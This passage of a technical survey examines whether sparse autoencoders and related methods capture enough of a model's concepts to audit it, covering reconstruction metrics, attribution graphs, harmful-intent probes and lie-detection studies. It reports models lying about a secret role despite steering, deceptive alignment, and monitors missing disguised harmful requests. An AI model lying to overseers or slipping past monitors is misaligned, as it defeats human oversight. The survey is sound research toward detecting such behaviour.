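In Qwen-2.5-7B, the strongest direction holds 99.888% of the variance (w), so the ordinary score understates the error in the rest of the activation by a factor of about 890. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33% of the variance outside that direction. A code that recorded only the position along the strongest direction would already score 99.89%. If the SAE lost a concept that held 5% of the remaining variance, its ordinary score would fall by about 0.006 percentage points.

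The SAEs in the table all have 64 active latents and four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions.

| Model | Variance in strongest direction | Variance explained | Unexplained outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

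The Qwen SAE has the highest variance explained but the worst reconstruction of everything else, so variance explained is a poor way to compare dictionaries for different models.

How much this affects a published dictionary depends on how its developers prepared the activations. Delisle and Tan compared the error outside the strongest direction with the total error. The typical ratio was 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. OpenAI rescales each token's activation before encoding it. When Delisle and Tan scored the same GPT-2 dictionary on the original activations, the ratio rose from 1.03 to 10.9. For Qwen Scope, leaving out the most extreme 0.8% of activations reduced the ratio to about 1.03. Engels and colleagues measured error using Gemma Scope, so this problem should hardly affect their results.

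### Latents that change from run to run

If a dictionary listed the model's concepts, retraining it from different random starting values should give mostly the same list. Delisle and Tan counted a latent as recurring if the second dictionary had a vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own vector. By this standard, roughly half to two-thirds of latents recurred, depending on the model.

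In GPT-2, the latents that seemed most important recurred much less often than randomly picked ones. The researchers ranked latents by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero in the spliced reconstruction. Of the top 50, 47 failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 picked at random. Results were similar in four other models with a very dominant direction. In the two Gemma models, where that direction is weaker, about nine in ten of the top 50 recurred.

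An SAE can rebuild the strongest direction in many ways, which explains the difference. Let v be a unit vector along that direction and u any unit vector perpendicular to it, and suppose the dictionary contains

$$d_+=\cos\theta\,v+\sin\theta\,u,\qquad d_-=\cos\theta\,v-\sin\theta\,u.$$

Adding the two vectors cancels the u parts and leaves only v, so the pair reconstructs the signal exactly. Another training run can do the same with a different u, and TopK SAE training favors neither. With θ at 60°, deleting one latent causes as much squared error as deleting both, and three-quarters of that error lies along u, which is unrelated to the original activation. In four models, removing only the parts of the top latents outside the strongest direction did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latents. These latents therefore rank highly mainly because deleting one breaks a cancellation.

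An auditor who can examine only a few latents might well start with this ranking. Delisle and Tan tested whether the top latents control anything recognizable by editing five of a model's top 50 to try to switch its choice between "is" and "are". This worked about 65% of the time in Gemma-2-2B, but never in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen.

Their main repair is to subtract the strongest direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Two repairs that take less compute also work. Ranking the latents without the 1% to 4% most aligned with the strongest direction gives similar recurrence and requires no retraining. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on the latents' strengths raised recurrence from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

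The repair helps less with completeness. In Qwen, the unexplained variance outside the strongest direction fell from 33% to 22%, and splicing in the reconstruction did 44% less damage to the model's predictions. One reason is that the ordinary SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active latents on the strongest direction whenever a massive activation occurred. In the other models, the unexplained variance fell by at most a twentieth of its previous value. Recurrence across the whole dictionary also stayed between 44% and 68%.

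If a latent doesn't recur in another run, that run may still represent the same information with a different combination of latents. Delisle and Tan cite Gerasimov and others, who found that the spaces spanned by the latents mostly recur. But an auditor reads the latents' labels, and much of the list of labels depends on the random starting values.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong latents

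Nobody knows the full list of concepts in a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from a known list. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to represent the concepts and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct numbers of total and active latents. They counted a concept as recovered if some dictionary vector pointed in nearly the same direction.

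In the more realistic version, some concepts were thousands of times more common than others. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%, and almost all of those were common.

This can happen because some concepts are much more common than others. The logarithm of each concept's probability was uniformly distributed, with probabilities from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16. The most common 9% of concepts therefore account for about 59% of all occurrences, while the rarer half account for about 0.7%. A dictionary could omit the rarer half and lose less than 1% of the variance. A concept like an intention to deceive, which might be active on very few inputs, would probably be in that half.

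When all the concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three SAEs recovered almost none and still explained about 67% of the variance. The TopK result shows that recovery was possible, so the other three must have learned a different dictionary that reconstructed the data fairly well.

These experiments are good evidence that a dictionary can explain around 70% of the variance and still be mostly wrong. They don't show how many concepts a real SAE recovers, because many real SAEs score higher and the artificial concepts were independent and crowded into very few dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations between concepts would only make recovery harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results with correlated concepts support this, though real activations may also have structure that makes it easier.

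Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with three partly random ones. One kept its dictionary vectors fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder fixed. The third, called soft-frozen, let each dictionary vector move only as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. The soft-frozen SAEs came close to the ordinary ones on every measure:

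| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe on one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This comparison is less damning than it looks, because the soft-frozen dictionary can still learn a good deal. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction allows a vector to turn by 37°, so a vector that starts perpendicular to a concept can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With completely fixed dictionary vectors, variance explained fell to 0.58, and the editing score was at most 0.62. These fixed vectors matched the ordinary SAE's probe accuracy in one comparison, but a probe uses only the latents' strengths, which come from the encoder,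 and the encoder was still learning.

As Korznikov and colleagues conclude, the experiment does show that none of these scores can be used to establish that the dictionary vectors match the model's concepts. They describe this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves.

The interpretability result also weakens statement 3. Even with a fixed random encoder, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, so a plausible label is weak evidence that a latent is one of the model's own concepts.

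### Keeping the error in the explanation

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, include the missing information in the explanation as error nodes. In their experiment, described earlier, they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with sparse latents. They call the version whose latents contribute to several layers a cross-layer transcoder, and they also trained one for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

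Replacing every MLP with these reconstructions is a severe splice test, because errors compound from layer to layer. Although the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of 11.5%, the altered model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The researchers had picked these prompts to exclude very predictable tokens. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents and an error of 21.7%.

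To study a single prompt, they therefore add back the transcoder's errors and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The result matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt, but only because the errors were added back. They then draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs and the errors. An arrow shows how much one node contributes directly to another. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

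The graph scores depend on a measure of influence. Take the absolute value of each arrow's weight, and rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. Let A be the matrix of these shares. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the path's strength, and the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the two scores. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens rather than errors, averaged over nodes with each node weighted by its influence on the output. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens through latents, rather than starting at an error node.

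Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent gets 80% of its input from a token and 20% from another error node. The completeness score is 80%, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The replacement score is stricter because it falls with every step in a path.

Ameisen and colleagues score two graphs of one example prompt. The cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The survey reports that 39% and 63% of influence passed through error nodes in this experiment. These figures equal one minus the replacement scores, so they appear to describe one prompt rather than an average.

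The cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths could explain most of the difference in replacement. On another example prompt, its paths averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the separate transcoders. If each step kept a fraction of 0.80 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with the separate ones, paths of those lengths would keep about 0.60 (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 (0.78^3.7). Nearly equal losses at each step would therefore produce roughly the observed gap.

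The full graph is too large to inspect, so people read a pruned version, which is less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, the default settings cut the graph to 55 nodes, and its completeness score is 0.70 when the removed nodes count as errors.

Error nodes are useful because they show an auditor where the explanation fails on a particular input. Haiku refused one prompt that used scrambled spelling and capitals to request a program that steals passwords. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. An auditor couldn't learn this from the average reconstruction error. Many of the inputs that matter for safety are, like this prompt, unlike ordinary text.

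A perfect completeness score would still not justify the auditor's conclusion, because the graph omits some of the computation by design. It doesn't show why the model attended to one token instead of another. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The graph also leaves out inactive latents by default, although suppressing a latent can affect the output. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and it answers questions about famous people partly because other latents switch these off.

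The labels may also be wrong. In two-digit addition, where researchers can test every input, Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled many latents. For instance, they had labelled a latent for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as one for any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be much less reliable for something like refusal, where nobody can list all the inputs.

Haiku's transcoder also splits general concepts, as large SAEs do. When the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", no latent was active on all twelve.

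### What a certificate of faithfulness covers

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) offers a mathematical certificate for an SAE. The certificate bounds the original model's expected prediction loss, but it does not prove that the SAE is complete.

They first run the SAE on a calibration set and record every latent that ever appears among the largest k. They then build a spliced model that can use only those latents. If $R(M)$ is the original model's expected loss, then with high probability

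$$R(M)\ \le\ \hat R_{\text{SAE}}+\hat\epsilon+\Delta\,\hat\eta+\text{sampling terms}.$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{SAE}}$ is the spliced model's average loss on new text, $\hat\epsilon$ is the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes, and $\hat\eta$ is the share of new texts that need a latent absent from the calibration set. Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The sampling terms shrink with more test text. An SAE passes if the right-hand side is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

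At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the first three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits. With 10,000 test sequences, the bound is 7.9 bits, compared with 17.0 for uniform guessing. Measuring the original model directly gives a tighter bound of 5.5 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the certificate is therefore useful only for what it indicates about the SAE.

Beating uniform guessing is a very weak test. The SAE for layer 20 passes with enough test text, even though the spliced model's top choice for the next token matches the original's only 36% of the time. The SAEs for layers 4 to 16 would fail with any amount of text. This failure probably reflects the SAEs, or how the researchers used them, more than the layers. At layer 16, the reconstruction raised the loss by 5.4 bits, whereas Delisle and Tan's SAE for the same layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B raised it by only about 0.13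 bits. The difference may have arisen because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the k largest latents, even for SAEs whose developers may not have trained them that way.

The certificate also depends on assumptions that often fail in a safety audit. The test texts, each 32 tokens long, must be independent random samples from the same source as the texts the claim is about, so the certificate doesn't cover an unusual, deliberately chosen prompt. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also mix the model's predictions half and half with uniform guessing to keep the loss bounded. Because the certificate concerns an average, it can hardly detect the loss of a rare concept. They also say that it doesn't cover the meaning or causal role of any latent.

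One part of it could still be useful to an auditor. With 280,000 calibration tokens, 98% of the latents in the Llama-3-8B dictionary had appeared, but 25% of new texts needed one that hadn't. With eight times as much calibration text, that share fell to 0.3%. An auditor who examined only the latents from a modest sample of text would therefore keep encountering new ones.

### Evidence that would bear on completeness

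Developers could test a dictionary's completeness directly by planting concepts in a model. They would train the model to have several hidden behaviors, give its dictionary to auditors who don't know what the behaviors are, and record the share that the auditors identify. Anthropic has applied its attribution graphs to one model with a hidden goal. With more planted concepts, developers could estimate how many such concepts auditors would miss. For example, if auditors found all 20 planted concepts, developers could say with 95% confidence that auditors would find at least 86% of concepts of that kind.

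The planted concepts have to resemble the ones the auditor worries about. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the overall recovery rate hid a large difference between common and rare concepts, so a test should report recall separately by concept frequency. A behavior trained into a model quickly might also be easier to find than one that developed gradually.

Splice tests on rare inputs can show that a dictionary is incomplete for a particular behavior. Suppose a model withholds information whenever a user asks about a certain subject, and an experimenter runs the splice test on only those prompts. If the model stops withholding the information, the reconstruction error probably contained something the behavior needed. Any damage of that size might disrupt the behavior, however, so as a control the experimenter should also test other errors that affect the model's other behaviors about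 as much. If the model still withholds the information, the code contains enough to produce the behavior. An auditor who found no relevant latent would then know that the problem lies in the labels or the search.

Both tests require somebody to choose the concept or behavior in advance, but comparing several dictionaries trained from different starting values does not. If each run found concepts independently, and all concepts were equally easy to find, the share of one run's latents that recur in another would estimate the share of all findable concepts that a single run finds. The recurrence rates of 44% to 68% would then mean that each dictionary misses 32% to 56% of findable concepts. In practice, common concepts are easier to find and recur most reliably, so this estimate would understate how many rare ones are missing, while latents that correspond to no concept would inflate it.

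## Detecting harmful intent from a sparse code in Gemma 2

Researchers with labelled examples of a concept can test directly whether an SAE preserves it. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a test for harmful intent, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They wanted to know whether SAEs help with a practical task, and chose recognizing harmful requests unlike those in the training data because they expected SAEs to do well at it. A probe on a whole activation can pick up many coincidences in its training examples, and they expected a probe limited to a few meaningful latents to pick up fewer and so generalize better.

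### Prompts and probes

The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless instructions from another. The researchers disguised some of the harmful requests with text meant to get past a model's safeguards. They also made some harmless prompts look harmful, such as by asking the model only to count the words in a harmful request. A probe therefore had to distinguish harmful intent from a dangerous topic, as in the nerve-agent example earlier. The labels depended on the user's intent, whether or not the model refused.

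The probes all used activations from layer 20. They were trained on 4,046 prompts, validated on 1,014 and tested on 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts. The out-of-distribution prompts came from other datasets and used disguises and harmless tasks that the training prompts lacked. The scores below are AUCs, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

| What the probe reads | Familiar prompts | New prompts |
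|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Reconstruction, original SAE | 0.998 | about 0.95 |
| Reconstruction, SAE finetuned on chat data | 0.998 | about 0.96 |
| About 20 latents | nearly perfect | distinctly worse than the activation |
| One latent | much worse than the activation | usually worse, sometimes close after finetuning |

The probe on activations was nearly perfect even on new prompts, so Gemma's activations contain the distinction in a form that a linear classifier can use. The probe on one latent couldn't fit even the training prompts. A probe on about 20 latents fit them well but generalized worse than the probe on activations, whereas the researchers had predicted it would generalize better.

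### What the reconstruction loses

A probe on 20 latents can fail even if the code has kept everything, because the information may be spread over many more latents. A probe on the reconstruction doesn't have this problem. If its weights are w, its score is

$$w^\top\hat x=\sum_i z_i\,(w^\top d_i)+\text{constant},$$

so it can draw on every active latent. It is also the same kind of classifier, in the same number of dimensions, as the probe on activations. The only thing missing from its input is the reconstruction error, which makes it the most direct test here of what the SAE discards. By the data-processing inequality, anything the reconstruction reveals about intent must have come through the code.

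On new prompts, the original SAE's reconstruction lowered the AUC by 0.048, which could make a monitor much less effective. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, and the monitor is allowed to flag 1% of harmless prompts. It would catch about 98% of harmful prompts at an AUC of 0.999, but only about half at 0.951.

On familiar prompts, using the reconstruction lowered the probe's score by only 0.002. The SAE may reconstruct the new prompts less accurately, as happened with Russian text in an earlier example, and so lose the information. Or the reconstructions may still contain the information, but along a direction that a probe trained on familiar reconstructions doesn't use. Training another probe on reconstructions of the new prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

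DeepMind's original SAE was trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with no model replies, so it might have lacked concepts specific to chat. Smith and colleagues estimate that finetuning it on real chat data closed only about half the gap between SAE probes and probes on activations. The loss in the reconstruction shrank by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039.

A shortage of relevant data probably doesn't explain the rest. Training a new SAE entirely on chat data worked about as well as finetuning. Resetting some latents to let them learn new concepts made no significant difference, and neither did adding the probes' own training prompts to the finetuning data. The researchers don't know why, and they suspect their measurements are noisy. One plausible reason is that finetuning changed the data but not the training objective. The SAE was still trained to minimize squared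 error with few latents, so if harmful intent accounts for little of the variance, leaving it out would add little to the error.

### Why the sparse probes did worse

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept in the model, or any simple combination of a few. In that case, even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it, and the linear probe would be adding up many weak clues. The idea of harm may also depend on the values of whoever labelled the data, although the linear probe's strong generalization would then be surprising.

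Alternatively, the model may have the relevant concepts, but the SAE may represent them badly or lack some of them. The SAE may also represent misleading clues just as well as real ones, in which case training a sparse probe would not favor the real ones. The researchers guess that several of these explanations are partly right.

A probe on the SAE's reconstruction did worse than one on the activation. If the SAE were perfect and intent were merely spread over many latents, the two would have done equally well. Loss in the SAE must therefore account for at least part of the 20-latent probe's shortfall, though how much is unclear.

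A reader of the study objected that the comparison favors the supervised probe by design. The probe learns the benchmark's definition of harmful intent from labels, while the SAE is trained without labels and might learn a slightly different concept that the model actually uses. The reader suggested testing whether latents predict the model's own behavior, such as refusing. This is a good objection to the results from probes on a few latents, but it is weaker against the reconstruction result, because that probe had the same labels as the probe on activations.

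Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argues that sparse probing doesn't test whether an SAE is complete. Even if an SAE split activations into understandable parts with nothing missing, a classifier limited to a few of those parts might not generalize any better than an ordinary one. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study, replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that a clear gap suggests the SAE hasn't found the right concepts. Marks's reasoning is sound, and the reconstruction probe is again better evidence of what the SAE loses.

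The SAE helped the researchers find a flaw in their data, a benefit that the scores don't reflect. In an early version of the data, one of the best latents for detecting harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless dataset contained questions, and they removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Without that correction, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks, so some of its success is due to the SAE.

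The DeepMind team reduced its work on basic SAE research after these results and similar ones from other groups.

### Results on other tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognizing happy tweets or front-page headlines. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of several probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations, then picked again after adding probes on 16 or 128 SAE latents. They chose an SAE probe on 14 tasks, but adding the SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data. The SAE probes also gave no overall benefit with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where the researchers had hoped meaningful latents would help.

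On eight tasks with changed test data, the SAE probes often generalized worse than ordinary ones. One task was to recognize sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. A monitor built on such a latent would miss harmful requests in another language, even if the latent's label were right.

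A stronger baseline can also remove much of an apparent advantage. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the text. The share of tasks on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes, which used only the last token's activation, rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

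The DeepMind result therefore seems to hold for many known concepts, but these comparisons don't show how much information the codes lost, since most latents were unavailable to the probes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known concepts, so a gap between probes and SAEs can't be explained by the target not being a real concept. Probes on the activations reached an average F1 score of 0.974 (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found), compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE.

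These benchmarks are better for showing large differences between SAEs than for choosing between similar ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that the version of probing based on the 113 tasks was the most reliable of six measures. Its score hardly changed with a different random seed, but it was poor at separating variants of one SAE design. Two other measures could give lower scores to SAEs that had trained for longer.

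### Tests on deception

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared activations with SAE latents for detecting lies by Gemma 2 27B. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from a general dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. They also trained separate probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half. For the separate probes, they asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, supplied the answer "No", and read the activation at the end.

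| Kind of lie | General probe: activations | General probe: latents | Same-lie probe: activations | Same-lie probe: latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the model itself, on instruction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

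The AUCs for latents are close to those for activations, so the code seems to have kept most of the information these probes use to detect lies. The general probes fail because a direction learned from one kind of lie doesn't work on others, and on denials of hazardous knowledge it did worse than guessing. A lossless SAE wouldn't fix this. Moustafa and colleagues didn't test whether the small differences in AUC were statistically significant, and they tested latents at only one layer.

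A probe that detects lies may also rely on latents that the model hardly uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They ranked the latents at layer 20 by how closely their dictionary vectors matched a known truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top latents were the same in both rankings. Removing sets of these shared latents flipped 13% to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for other latents that matched the probe and 1% for random ones.

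When the researchers ranked latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the first two figures were closer together, at 12% and 8.5%. Most flips were from "true" to "false", and they didn't make the answers more accurate. These latents therefore affect the answer, but they don't control whether the model answers honestly.

In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B kept lying about its secret role in a game even when the researchers turned latents with deception-related labels all the way up or down. The same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas. Either the dictionary lacked what produced the lies or the automatic labels were wrong, so an auditor who relied on those labels would have watched the wrong latents.

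### Equal error, different losses

If an SAE loses a distinction because its training goal gives that distinction little weight, changing the goal might help. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, studies this with readouts, which are linear predictors refitted to the reconstructions. Let X be a matrix with n activations as its rows, and let y contain the values to predict, such as 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for others. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights by an amount λ, gives the predictions $K_X y$, where

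$$K_X=X(X^\top X+n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top.$$

The readout distortion for y is then $\|K_Xy-K_{\hat X}y\|^2$, the squared difference between the predictions from the activations and those from the reconstructions.

Two SAEs with equal reconstruction error can differ in this distortion. Suppose the data consist of the activation (1, 0), which contains concept A, and (0, 1), which contains concept B. One SAE halves the first activation and keeps the second, and a second SAE does the reverse. Both have a squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per activation. With λ = 0.5, the prediction for A on the activation that contains it is 0.5 from the original activations. It falls to 0.2 with the first SAE but stays at 0.5 with the second. Deshpande proves that such pairs exist for every positive λ, so an auditor can't tell from error and sparsity which concept's predictions the SAE has distorted.

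The decoder-preserving SAE minimizes readout distortion along with squared error. To see the effect, ignore sparsity and suppose the SAE can keep only some directions. Omitting a direction of strength σ costs σ² in squared error, but its readout cost is

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n\lambda}\right)^2,$$

which never exceeds 1. Very strong directions therefore no longer dominate the total. If all targets count equally, stronger directions still come first, but a researcher can give chosen targets more weight. For example, directions with σ² equal to 9nλ and nλ have costs of 0.81 and 0.25, so the weaker one takes priority once its weight is more than about 3.2 times the other's.

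On GPT-2 small, treating all targets equally reduced readout distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% in three pairs of training runs and slightly lowered reconstruction error. About two-thirds of random targets clearly improved, but roughly 9% clearly got worse. Splicing the new reconstructions into the model disturbed its predictions on ordinary text slightly less than splicing in the standard SAE's reconstructions, but accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence.

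Preserving readouts also didn't give concepts cleaner latents. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes on five latents had an AUC 0.004 lower with the new method. A result on artificial data is more promising for an auditor with a particular concept in mind. Giving weight to a chosen family of targets cut their distortion by 25% without increasing reconstruction error. Doing the same for harmful intent in a language model would require labelled examples, and it might still leave the concept spread over many latents.

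### Fine-grained safety latents

SAEs can represent many specific safety concepts when their training data contain them. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B's activations for texts about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. They collected explanations for 1,758 latents related to these subjects. To find candidate latents, they used pairs of texts that were as similar as possible except that only one contained the concept, and looked for latents that fired mainly on that text.

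Their comparison of SAEs for one MLP is also strong evidence against choosing an SAE by its error alone:

| Active latents | Squared error | Safety latents found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The reconstruction error falls steadily as the number of active latents rises, but the number of safety latents peaks at 200 active latents and then drops to zero. The SAE with 2,000 active latents may still contain the safety information, since it reconstructs the activation almost perfectly. But its input has only 2,048 dimensions, so it can probably do this without giving any concept its own latent. A high count of safety latents doesn't prove good coverage, because some of them could be splits of one concept. Predictions based on the written explanations correlated only modestly with the latents'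 real activity, averaging 0.29 for the SAE with 200 active latents.

The latents helped explain one failure. The model refused a request involving child exploitation in English but not in Hindi, and latents for the relevant concepts fired weakly or not at all on the Hindi version. The SAE could have missed the concepts in Hindi, as the "living room" latent missed French, but the failure to refuse makes it more likely that the model hadn't recognized them. In another test, though, the model confidently identified a website as pornographic while three latents that usually track such sites barely fired. Weng and colleagues say that their evidence is mostly correlational and that their collection doesn't yet cover deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals.

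### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most of the negative results concern the wrong use of SAEs. Someone who already knows the concept can label examples and train a probe without going through a lossy code. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept matters, because they produce a manageable list to search. For instance, researchers applied SAEs to data on which chatbot responses people prefer and found that people often favored toxic ones.

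An unreliable latent matters much less for this use than for detection, because once it has suggested a concept, researchers can label data for that concept and test it without the SAE. They still need to run that test. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that inserting a few associated words into text that involved no reasoning made 45% to 90% of the candidate "reasoning" latents fire.

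Discovering a latent for a concept is good evidence that the model represents it, but an SAE can't show that a concept is absent. If a latent suggests that a model tracks whether its user is a child, an experimenter can test whether it does. But an auditor who finds no latent for an intention to deceive can't tell whether the model lacks that concept or the dictionary failed to capture it. The ability to discover concepts is the strongest argument for SAEs, but it gives little support to the claim that their dictionaries are complete.

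In a later comment on the study, a member of the DeepMind team compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which help people make partial sense of data without revealing its true units. The researcher thinks SAEs could still suggest useful hypotheses but is unsure whether they do so better than methods that need no access to activations. Marks sees more value in using SAEs to control what a classifier relies on when nobody has the data to isolate it. In one experiment, he and others made a classifier of people's professions depend less on gender by removing gender-related latents, without using labelled examples of gender. It later turned out that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

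## Natural language autoencoders: text as the code

An SAE's latents need labels before anyone can read them, and the labels are often wrong. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that encodes activations as English text, which needs no labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA). English descriptions aren't limited to a fixed set of concepts, so an NLA could describe a concept that no SAE has a latent for, but it can also describe things that aren't in the activation.

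### From activation to text and back

The copy that writes, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt containing a placeholder token. The researchers put the activation h where the placeholder's own vector would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs, z. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into the reconstruction. Training minimizes

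$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1. As *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes, this discards the activation's original length, which an SAE would try to reconstruct.

At first, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because a language model has never been given its own middle-layer activations in place of words. The researchers therefore started by having Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. With this training alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

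In the next stage, the verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that lead to a lower reconstruction error more likely, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned from the summaries. Both the summaries and the penalty matter because the reconstruction error doesn't depend on whether a person can read the text. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the variance explained kept rising.

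The finished NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance, so at least a fifth is missing.

### The rate of an English explanation

An explanation has at most about 500 tokens. The ordinary 410M model described earlier had a loss of 2.41 on Wikipedia text, or 3.5 bits per token, which suggests about 1,740 bits for an explanation of that length.

Some of those bits have nothing to do with the activation, because the verbalizer picks its words partly at random. The information that the text carries about the activation is

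$$I(h;z)=H(z)-H(z\mid h),$$

where H(z) is the entropy of explanations across all activations and H(z|h) is the entropy that remains once the activation is known. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study from summer 2026 on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, gives a rough value for H(z|h). After training on summaries, the verbalizer's loss was 1.39 per token, presumably in nats, which is 2.0 bits. Subtracting this from 3.5 leaves about 1.5 bits per token, or 740 bits per explanation. That is about half the rate of the GPT-2 SAE code described earlier. The inputs to this estimate come from different models and kinds of text, and reinforcement learning changes both entropies, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high.

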